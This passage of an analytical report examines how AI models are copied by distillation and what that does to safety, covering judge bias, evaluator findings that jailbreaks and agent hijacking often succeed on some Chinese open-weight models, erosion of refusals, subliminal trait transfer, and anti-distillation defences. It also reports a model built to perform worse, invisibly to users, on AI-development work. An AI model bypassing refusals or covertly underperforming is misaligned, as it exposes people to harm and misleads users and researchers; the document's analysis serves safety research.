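Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both use it, one of them hires her only 80% of the time, compared with 84% when both rely on recruiters, because two independent teams seldom both overlook her. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, for recruiters of any accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would choose even though they would end up worse off. A sufficiently accurate algorithm avoids this problem, and in this example one that picked her more than 84% of the time would leave both firms better off.

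Kim and colleagues tested similar ideas with real CVs and 20 language models. They assumed that every firm is hiring for the same job and interviews the quarter of applicants its model ranks highest. If 20 firms chose independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been unsuitable, so not all of the difference is unfair. But applying to more firms helped rejected applicants much less than it would have if the models judged independently.

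Similarity between models also had benefits. In a fuller simulation of the job market, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the same people received several offers and could choose. Firms hired the best people when they used the latest models from different companies, which were more alike than a random selection but also more accurate. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a theoretical study of another hiring market, concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a serious risk to overall welfare. However, shared failures are more dangerous where a second system exists only to catch the first one's mistakes than in hiring, where another firm can still employ someone the first one overlooked.

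AI developers increasingly use models to grade other models. In Goel and colleagues' tests, all nine judge models gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. Using another company's model as the judge does not remove this bias if the two companies' models make the same mistakes.

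### The variety that copying adds

Without copying, there might be far fewer models. Few organisations can afford to train a strong model from scratch, and if no one else could offer one, more people would use the same system. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, far more applicants got no interview when every firm used the same model than when firms used different models, even if those models all came from one company. Having ten imperfect copies may therefore protect people better than having only the original, though not as well as having ten independent models.

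Copying also lets developers adapt a model to uses that its maker neglected. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 to create training material in languages other than Chinese, and Cursor turned Kimi K2.5 into a model for programmers. Hobbyists and small companies do the same on a larger scale. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) collected 455 widely used models of up to 3 billion parameters with documented origins, some of them three steps removed from the original model.

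Models built this way differ most in what their developers changed. A medical model and a legal model built on the same base model may have different vocabularies and skills but still share a flaw from that base. Different groups trained the twelve descendants of R1 by different methods, yet all twelve kept R1's sentence patterns. Counting models or developers therefore overstates their independent variety. Nobody appears to have measured whether the new uses and languages outweigh the similarity that copying adds, and the two are hard to compare.

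Differences between models also affect how much they can gain from each other. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones that had specialised in a task. The larger models improved most when the two had made different mistakes before training, and this link weakened but remained after accounting for the gap in accuracy. In ordinary distillation a weaker model learns from a stronger one, so the result may not apply there. If it does, followers will gain less from each round of copying as their models come to resemble the leader's.

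## What happens to safety when a model is copied

R1's sentence patterns survived copying, but it is less clear that a model's caution does. In its February report on the Chinese distillation campaigns, Anthropic stated that "illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards", then wrote more cautiously that such models are "unlikely to retain" them. In terms of the Price equation, this is a claim about transmission loss, and Anthropic published no tests of any copy to support it. The company also had an interest in the answer, because a loss of safeguards would make copying a national security problem rather than mainly a commercial one.

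The claim must be partly true, because some safeguards are filters that run separately from the model. A student cannot learn these from the model's answers, so the follower has to build its own. Other safeguards are part of the model's own behavior, chiefly refusing dangerous requests. A student could learn these, because a refusal is also an answer.

### How refusals get lost

A student model learns only from answers to the prompts its developer chose. The campaigns Anthropic described concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning. A developer that asks Claude only for help with software and data collects few refusals, and its training data includes no examples of how Claude responds to someone who wants to build a weapon.

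The developer may also throw away the refusals it collects, even without meaning to weaken its model. When DeepSeek assembled 600,000 reasoning examples for R1, it kept only those with correct answers, which would exclude any refusal to solve a problem.

Later training can erode whatever caution remains. Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning on programming tasks, some of which involve breaking into software, and rewards only success. If the model refuses one of these tasks in 8 of 16 attempts and succeeds in the other 8 (invented numbers), the formula DeepSeek used for R1 gives each success a value of 1 and each refusal a value of −1. Training then makes the model less likely to refuse such tasks.

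DeepSeek's small distilled models never received safeguards, for yet another reason. They learned from examples that DeepSeek had collected before R1's last stage of training, which rewarded harmless answers.

### Why refusals might carry over

Imitation passes on a model's style well, and caution is partly a matter of style. Gudibande and colleagues found that the 2023 imitators had learned little of ChatGPT's knowledge but produced less toxic text than the base models. They concluded that the imitators had picked up ChatGPT's safety guidelines along with its style.

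Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests might not take many examples. A thousand everyday answers from Claude were enough to make an open base model call itself Claude about half the time, so a thousand refusals might be enough too. A follower that wanted Claude's caution could send Claude dangerous requests and train its own model on the replies.

Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write politically cautious answers that would pass Chinese censorship. If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek collected these answers because it thought a model could learn evasiveness from examples.

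Caution learned by imitation may be shallow. A student model trained on Claude's refusals could learn to refuse anything that sounds alarming, yet help when someone describes the same task in neutral language.

### What evaluators have found

In September 2025, the American evaluator CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models. It found that the most secure of them, an update of R1 called R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

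These results are poor, but they don't show that copying caused them. R1 probably did not get its reasoning by distilling o1, so if anything it is an example of a model with weak safeguards that was not mainly a copy.

There is less evidence on Moonshot's models. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 for capability and censorship, but not for refusals. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or from attacking a simulated company network. K3 completed all 32 steps of that attack in one of ten attempts.

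GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did better in some respects. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes these tests:

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Result |
|---|---|
| 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, such as sabotage | Refused most |
| The same requests with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Still refused most |
| 31 public methods of hijacking an agent | None succeeded |
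| 10 tasks that involved building an exploit step by step | Never refused |
| Sensitive questions about biology | Answered more than American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models |

GLM-5.2 refused people who stated a malicious purpose, but not people who asked for the exploit without giving a purpose. A student model that had learned only to avoid alarming words would behave this way, but so would a model whose developer wanted to sell it to security companies, because those companies build exploits as part of their ordinary work.

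Z.AI's GLM-5.2 may be evidence that distillation doesn't always remove safeguards. US agencies accuse Z.AI of distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry had already suggested in June that GLM-5.2 was a distillation of those two models, and that Z.AI did not respond to a request for comment. If the accusation is true, a distilled model resisted jailbreaks and hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models that CAISI had tested. However, a security consultant told Axios for the same article that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2, which is a reason for caution about CAISI's results.

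DeepSeek, by contrast, ran the smallest of the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February, yet its later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had very weak safeguards. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report that attackers with little skill got past them 98 to 100% of the time in tests covering cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. More distillation therefore doesn't seem to be consistently associated with weaker safeguards, although a comparison of two developers can't establish much.

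Some of these tests also compare models under different conditions. CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with their filters on, as the public gets them, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.AI may add. Anzen Research, which audited Kimi K3, warns that some refusal scores measure the hosting company's behaviour as well as the model's. Part of the difference between American and Chinese models may therefore come from their filters, which a student model could not have copied.

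### Copying or the developer's own choices

None of these evaluations separates the effect of copying from the decisions of the company that did it. To separate them, researchers could train two copies of one base model on the same prompts, one with a rival's answers and the other with answers from people or the developer's own model, then give both the same safety training. Any remaining difference in safety would come from the rival's answers. A third copy, without the safety training, would show how much safety the developer could have added through that training.

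R1's distilled versions offer part of such an experiment, because the models DeepSeek started from are public. Most were base models, which refuse few requests to begin with. The largest, Llama 3.3 70B, was an assistant that had already been through Meta's safety training, so it is the best one to test before and after DeepSeek's training. But a fall in safety would show only that this training had weakened Meta's safeguards. Training on mathematics from any source might do the same, so the comparison would still need a control. CAISI's figures can't settle this because they cover R1 but not its distilled versions.

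Censorship is indirect evidence that the developer's choices matter a great deal. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, compared with 7% in English. Chinese web text may account for some of this. The Kimi models probably also learned from Claude's text, but they are unlikely to have got this trait from it. Developers seem able to add restraint where they have a reason to, which suggests that its absence elsewhere is at least partly a decision.

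An opinion article in Just Security blames Chinese developers for their models' weak safeguards. It argues that American companies test their models rigorously and publish extensive documentation, while Chinese companies do neither. If so, even a Chinese model trained without any answers from American models would probably have weak safeguards.

### Traits that survive filtering

A careful follower might try to control what its model inherits by reading the teacher's answers and removing anything unwanted. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that this can fail, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) both describe the procedure:

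1. Researchers give a model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. This is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher for something unrelated, such as continuing the sequence 845, 778, 982.
3. They remove any output that refers to the trait.
4. They train a fresh copy of the original model, without the instruction, on the remaining numbers. This is the student.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

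After training on nothing but numbers, the student often chose cats more than it had before, in one case with the words "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that a filter on answer format had removed 23 to 38% of the number data, and that the effect also appeared with computer code and reasoning traces.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the teacher and student to start with the same weights. Each weight affects many outputs, so the change that makes the teacher say it loves cats also slightly changes the numbers it generates. When the student learns to generate those numbers, its weights move partly in the same direction as the teacher's did.

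A simplified version of the mathematics shows why. Let $\Delta$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ record how much each output on the number task shifts when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If training penalises the square of this difference, one step of gradient descent changes the student's weights by

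$$\delta = \eta J^\top J\Delta, \quad\text{so}\quad \Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The second expression measures how far the student moves in the teacher's direction, and it is never negative.

Suppose a model has only two weights, $a$ and $b$. The numbers it writes depend on $a + b$, and its love of cats depends on $a$ alone. The teacher's $a$ rises by 1, so $a + b$ does too. A student that starts with the teacher's original weights and is trained to match the numbers raises both weights equally, by 0.5 each, so it acquires half the teacher's love of cats. In a model with different starting weights, a love of cats might depend on $a - b$ instead. The same training would leave $a - b$ unchanged, so the student would learn to match the numbers without acquiring the love of cats.

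Cloud and colleagues' attempts to pass traits between different models mostly failed, which fits this account and suggests that subliminal learning matters little between most rivals. Moonshot and Anthropic do not start from the same weights, so Kimi K3 is unlikely to have picked up Claude's traits from text unrelated to them. The risk is greater among models with a common ancestor. For example, Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, so another company that started from K2.5 and trained on Composer 2's answers would come close to meeting the condition of shared starting weights.

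### Later experiments on subliminal learning

Later research weakened the condition but did not remove it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small open models, including versions of one design that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their training text, or both. It compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table shows how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and how much the animal's probability rose in those cases.

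| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

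Transfer can therefore happen without a shared start, but it is usually much weaker. Exceptions included a rise of 61 points in one pair that differed in both respects. Tang and colleagues tried many training settings to find out whether transfer could happen at all, so these percentages do not predict what an ordinary developer would see.

They also found that part of the signal is simply how often each number appears at the start of the biased teacher's answers. They took number sequences from an unbiased model and replaced each number with a random one, drawn to match those frequencies. Students of three Pythia models still acquired 40 to 92% of the original effect. In four OLMo models, the figure was only 5 to 36%.

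Researchers disagree about what causes subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, but Tang and colleagues produced it without LoRA by adjusting all the weights of a small Pythia model.

Ordinary text seems to carry traits between different models better than numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text. Transfer through text is more relevant to rival developers, because they train on prose and code from one another's models. Copies of copies can also inherit a trait. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, a trait that reached the first student in a chain faded slowly and was still present in later ones.

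Testing a student only for the teacher's trait may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can acquire a related trait more strongly than the one the teacher had. For instance, a teacher that prefers emerald might produce a student that prefers a similar colour.

Favourite animals and colours are much simpler than safeguards, so these experiments can't show whether a student would inherit caution. They do show that a developer can't rely on reading or filtering the training data to find out what its model will inherit, and has to test the model instead.

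### GLM-5.3 and hacking

GLM-5.3 is the clearest recent case of capability spreading ahead of safeguards. When Z.AI announced the model on 14 August 2026, the company warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.AI therefore held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

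Z.AI compared the model with Mythos 5, a version of Claude Fable 5 without cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. Baptista and Chen give Z.AI's figures:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws in code and confirming them | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning known flaws into working attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
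| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was thus about as good at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them.

On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the earlier model that Anthropic had restricted in April. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference too small to mean much. Crónica Viva's *IA* (2026), a news report on these tests, adds that GLM-5.3 found several flaws in a popular web browser and then built a page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

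GLM-5.3 often refused plainly harmful requests, but simple techniques got around its refusals. A misleading explanation of the task worked 64% of the time, another method worked 92% of the time, and an altered version of the model never refused. None of this worked on Claude with its safeguards in place. The comparison is partly unfair because outsiders cannot alter Claude's weights. The altered model's failure to refuse reflects the decision to release GLM-5.3's weights rather than the quality of its safety training. The 64% figure is a better measure of that training, though the comparison is still uneven because Claude also had filters.

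Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but others have confirmed that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code. The security company Irregular had it attempt 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed 3 at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 also repeatedly ignored instructions.

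Z.AI had already conceded, in effect, part of Anthropic's criticism. In August it described three layers of protection: filters that screen requests, checks on the purpose of a task while the model is reasoning, and the model's own training to refuse. It acknowledged that only the last would still work once people could download the weights. An article in the Chinese newspaper 证券时报, *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*, set this statement beside Anthropic's findings but included no new reply from the company.

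The two-week delay may itself be a copied safety practice. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who said it was, as far as they knew, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. The remark also counts against Just Security's claim that Chinese developers do no rigorous testing. But Z.AI's restriction was much weaker than the American ones. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out, whereas Z.AI restricted access only temporarily.

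It is unclear how much of GLM-5.3's hacking ability came from distillation. Claude's filters should have kept Z.AI from getting most answers about advanced cyberattacks, and only vetted organisations had access to Mythos. Z.AI could have trained this skill without using another model's answers, because a program can check automatically whether an exploit works, much as DeepSeek's programs checked R1-Zero's answers. If it did, stronger defences against distillation would not have stopped the capability from spreading.

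Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders some time. According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They had less than five months between its announcement in April and the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August.

### What open weights allow

A follower that builds on released weights starts with all of the original model's refusals intact, which is an advantage over distillation. But anyone with the weights can alter the model so that it stops refusing while keeping nearly all its other abilities. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's weights as Z.AI had released them, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. A developer can fix a closed model for all its users at once, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

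Removing refusals also has legitimate uses, because defenders need to write exploits to test their own systems. Z.AI said in September that 100 security companies had connected its GLM models to their products and operations. Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, but expect it to help attackers significantly too.

Open weights also let outsiders study a model without its developer's cooperation. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and Anzen Research published the logs and settings from its audit of K3 so that others could repeat it. Research on subliminal learning depends on such access. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them, so *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* concentrates on open-weight models.

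Outside study helps only if someone publishes the results. According to the Just Security article, whose author led AI diplomacy at the US State Department, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then languished inside the government. CAISI did not publish an evaluation of DeepSeek's models until eight months after R1's release.

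## How leading developers change their conduct when rivals copy them

A lag as short as the one between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 gives defenders little time to prepare and the leading developer little time to earn back what its model cost.

### What a lead is worth

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and brings in $150 million a month until a rival matches it (these numbers are invented). With a 12-month lead, the developer brings in $1.8 billion and makes a profit of $800 million. With a 6-month lead, it brings in $900 million and loses $100 million. It breaks even at just under seven months, so a developer that expects rivals to catch up in six would do better not to build the model.

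The example is too pessimistic in assuming that all customers leave on the day a rival catches up, although some do. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported just after Kimi K3's release that American companies were increasingly using open Chinese models, which were cheaper and about as good.

Economists have also found a reason to expect the opposite effect. *Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, compared competition and patents across British industries and found that companies innovated more as competition increased, up to a point, and less beyond it. The gain from a new product is the difference between what a company would earn with it and without it. In the example, a developer whose model is still unmatched already earns $150 million a month, so a replacement may add little. If rivals have matched the model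 and its earnings have dropped to $20 million, a successor that brings earnings back to $150 million adds $130 million a month. Aghion and colleagues described this as an incentive to escape competition.

Even then, the successor needs a lead of nearly eight months to earn back its $1 billion. Copying gives a developer more reason to pull ahead of its rivals but less time to profit from its lead. The 2005 study can't show which effect is stronger in AI, because it measured competition by profit margins, not by how quickly rivals copied new products.

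Leading developers' response to R1 looks more like an effort to stay ahead of imitators than discouragement from investing. Within a week of R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would bring some releases forward. A week later, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that it would spend about $75 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2025, up from about $52.5 billion in 2024. Releases have also been frequent in 2026. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on sale in June, and Fable 5.1 and 5.2 had followed by early December. Its next model down in June was Opus 4.8. By the end of October, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* directed users of that model's fast version to Opus 5.5.

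This evidence is weaker than it looks. Alphabet's data centres also serve existing customers, and the company had planned much of the spending before R1. A new version number may mark only a small improvement. The leaders also compete with one another, so they might have spent as much and released models as often even if nobody could copy them. Still, there is no sign yet that copying has made them stop developing new models. That could change if investors, who pay for much of this spending, came to share Jay Ritter's doubt that a company can stay profitable when rivals can copy its models.

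### Hiding the reasoning and screening the customers

Leaders can also try to slow copiers down by giving them less to work with. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning traces in 2024, and other leaders have since copied this defence. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT, Claude and Gemini models now all show customers a summary in place of the full trace.

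*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) lists other features that developers have withdrawn. Many no longer return token probabilities, which the original form of distillation relied on. Anthropic stopped letting customers write the opening words of Claude's answers, starting with Opus 4.6. Leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also showed that the system secretly added descriptions of tools that did not exist, presumably so that anyone training on the sessions would pick up useless material.

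Developers also restrict who can use their models. In February 2026 Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, the types distillers had used most often to gain access. Its ban on commercial use in China also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Such rules are hard to enforce against resellers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

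A developer sees only the part of a campaign that reaches its own models, so Anthropic also shares technical warning signs with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. The leading developers can discuss the subject through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) also warns about the loss of safeguards, but it avoids condemning distillation as such, since the members distil their own models and sometimes authorise others to distil them.

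### Answers that teach a copier less

A developer can also change the answers themselves. At many points in a text, a model has several possible continuations that would serve the reader about equally well but differ in how useful they would be for training another model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses a small stand-in for the copier's model to estimate which tokens would make a model trained on them perform worse, then raises the probability of those tokens. The aim is a reasoning trace that still leads to a good answer but makes poor training material.

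The same changes can also make the teacher's own answers worse. According to Libon and colleagues, settings that reduce a student's accuracy on school mathematics by about 40% also reduce the teacher's by about 20%. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial product. Both groups found in 2026 that such defences protect a model less well than the first tests had suggested.

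### Anthropic's changes to Claude

Anthropic's latest defences protect the reasoning trace without altering what Claude writes. Like OpenAI, Anthropic encrypts the full reasoning it sends to customers who build software on its models. The customers' software returns this encrypted reasoning, in "thinking blocks", with each new message. *Preserved thinking*, an Anthropic help article, explains that distillers could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning by editing the conversation that came before a block.

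Newer Claude models therefore accept a block only if the instructions, tools and messages before it have not changed since Claude produced it. Otherwise the request fails, unless the customer has chosen to have the block removed. The rule first applied to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, where Anthropic sees the most distillation. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to everyone.

Less capable models also can't read the blocks of the most capable ones, so a distiller can't take Fable's reasoning to a model with weaker safeguards. On several models, a block works only for the account that created it or a linked account, so a distiller can't move the blocks it has collected to a new account after Anthropic bans the old one.

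On 12 October, Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that, on early evidence, new methods had reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, an equivalent reduction.

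The figures come from Anthropic alone, and it can count only the distillation it recognises. If some distillers have switched to methods it can't yet detect, the true reduction is smaller. The remaining data could still be useful. A 99% cut to the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would have left 288,000 exchanges, nearly twice as many as it attributed to DeepSeek. Less data also doesn't necessarily mean a proportionally worse copy, since s1 learned from only 1,000 traces.

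Anthropic presents safety as a main reason for these defences, and it accuses Z.AI of distilling the hacking skills of leading American models. The defences also protect Anthropic's income, so it is impossible to tell from them alone how much each motive matters.

### What customers and outside researchers lose

Honest customers also edit conversations. Their software may summarise old messages to save space, change the available tools partway through a task, or insert a reminder and later delete it. *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic's technical documentation on the change, lists these and several other practices that programmers may now have to give up. A customer can keep an unchanged program running by letting the system drop the affected blocks. Claude then works without its earlier reasoning and may write much more, which the customer pays for. A company that sends easy steps to a cheaper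 Claude model also loses Fable's reasoning during those steps.

A programmer with an older account may see no errors in a tool that fails for customers with newer accounts. Anthropic points out that keeping conversations unchanged has the benefit of letting its system reuse earlier work, which makes requests cheaper and faster.

Users also lose some privacy. The Decoder reports that Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from Fable 5 for up to 30 days so that its safety filters can work, and for up to two years if the filters flag a violation.

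The sharpest dispute was over a different kind of restriction, which Anthropic placed on Fable 5 when it released the model in June. Fable 5 gave only limited help with building advanced language models, including designing training systems and AI chips. This guarded less against distillation than against competitors who might use Claude for engineering work. According to the model's safety report, quoted in Willison (2026), the limits would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic said that its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and that enforcing this through the model would avoid helping those most willing to break the rules.

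Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the hidden limits "shockingly hostile", and Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect said Anthropic seemed to trust nobody else to do AI research. Within days Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company kept the limits but made them visible. Fable 5 would now openly pass such requests to Opus 4.8, or give software developers a reason for any refusal. Anthropic said most programming and machine-learning work was unaffected, and cited national security as well as competition.

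Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the original arrangement as a silent switch to a weaker model, but the safety report said that Fable 5 would stay in place and perform worse. Reduced performance would have been worse for outside researchers than a switch, because anyone measuring how much Fable 5 could speed up AI development, an important question for safety, might have mistaken deliberately poor work for the model's best.

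Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, questioned the purpose of Anthropic's limits. He argued that if the aim was to stop AI from speeding up its own development, the company with the best model should not use it for that work and should let everyone else have it. This would remove the leader's advantage but also help followers catch up, so it would slow progress at the frontier only if they did not then overtake the leader. Anthropic's limits apply to anyone building an advanced model, whether by copying or by a new method, so they may reduce variety as well as imitation.

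### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

Copying could also make a leader less careful. One reason comes from the race game, in which developers skip precautions when doing so lets them win. Another is that a safeguard prevents less harm if a rival already offers the same dangerous capability without one.

OpenAI built this second argument into its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets the safeguards its models need. The version of April 2025 covers the case in which another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements, on four conditions:

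- It has rigorously confirmed that the risks have really changed.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It still keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of parts of the new framework, including this clause. The last condition sets a minimum that falls as the rival's standards fall. The third condition is stricter, but OpenAI judges its own compliance. The public announcement is the main protection, because outsiders could at least dispute OpenAI's reasoning. In a later document on its legal duties, OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

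The argument needs care because GLM-5.3 might count as such a system, yet it is clearly worse than Mythos 5 at developing attacks. Releasing a model as capable as Mythos 5 without safeguards would still give attackers a lot of help that they can't get from the open model.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed a commitment to pause development and deployment. The policy, first published in 2023, had set levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. The company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises, for example, to maintain its existing protections against chemical and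 biological weapons and to publish regular risk reports. Many of its other goals are nonbinding public targets.

In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Second, the "anti-regulatory political climate" had kept governments from acting. Third, the safeguards for the most capable models might be "very hard to meet unilaterally", since according to the research organisation RAND, the strongest standard for protecting model weights was not currently possible.

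Elsewhere Anthropic put more weight on competition. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost quotes a statement to Business Insider that cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. The later July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls the difficulty a collective action problem. It argues that if one company paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

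In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded such promises from AI companies are worthless. He considers the Wall Street Journal's explanation, "competitive pressures", oversimplified but not wrong.

### Copying or competition in general

Anthropic published its accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on 23 February and the new policy on 24 February. The timing suggests a connection, but the announcement of the policy does not mention distillation. Anthropic was campaigning against distillation that week, so it had strong reasons to mention it if it had driven the decision. Competitors who are "blazing ahead" also sound more like OpenAI and Google, which develop their own leading models, than like followers several months behind.

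Copying may have contributed indirectly by shortening developers' leads, which makes it harder to pause without falling behind. A developer can pause for six months and stay ahead if its lead is 12 months, but not if it is four.

Dependence on distillation has the opposite effect, however. A follower that trains on a leader's outputs runs short of better training material when the leader stops releasing better models. If Chinese developers depend on American models as much as Anthropic claims, a joint pause by the American leaders would slow them too, and they could not lead for long. A pause by Anthropic alone would slow them much less, because they could turn to GPT or Gemini. The case against pausing alone therefore rests mainly on competition among leaders and on followers that can advance through their own research.

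Stopping distillation would probably not have saved the commitment to pause. OpenAI and Google would still have been competing with Anthropic, the tests would still have been ambiguous, and governments would have acted no faster. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. A later Anthropic post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, similarly says that a company can put safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, but that guarding against a race to the bottom across the field requires verifiable coordination between industry and government.

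The new policy still commits Anthropic to following its stricter recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. In the race game, a similar strategy helped in long races and made no difference in short ones. Conditional restraint also depends on seeing what rivals are doing, which is difficult when each hides more of its work to prevent copying.

Careful practices can spread by imitation too. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one, and that some companies have since built similar filters against biological weapons. It had hoped for such a "race to the top". Looser practices can spread the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic now both have policies that consider what rivals do, though they may have done so independently, under the same pressure.

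### When customers pay for safety

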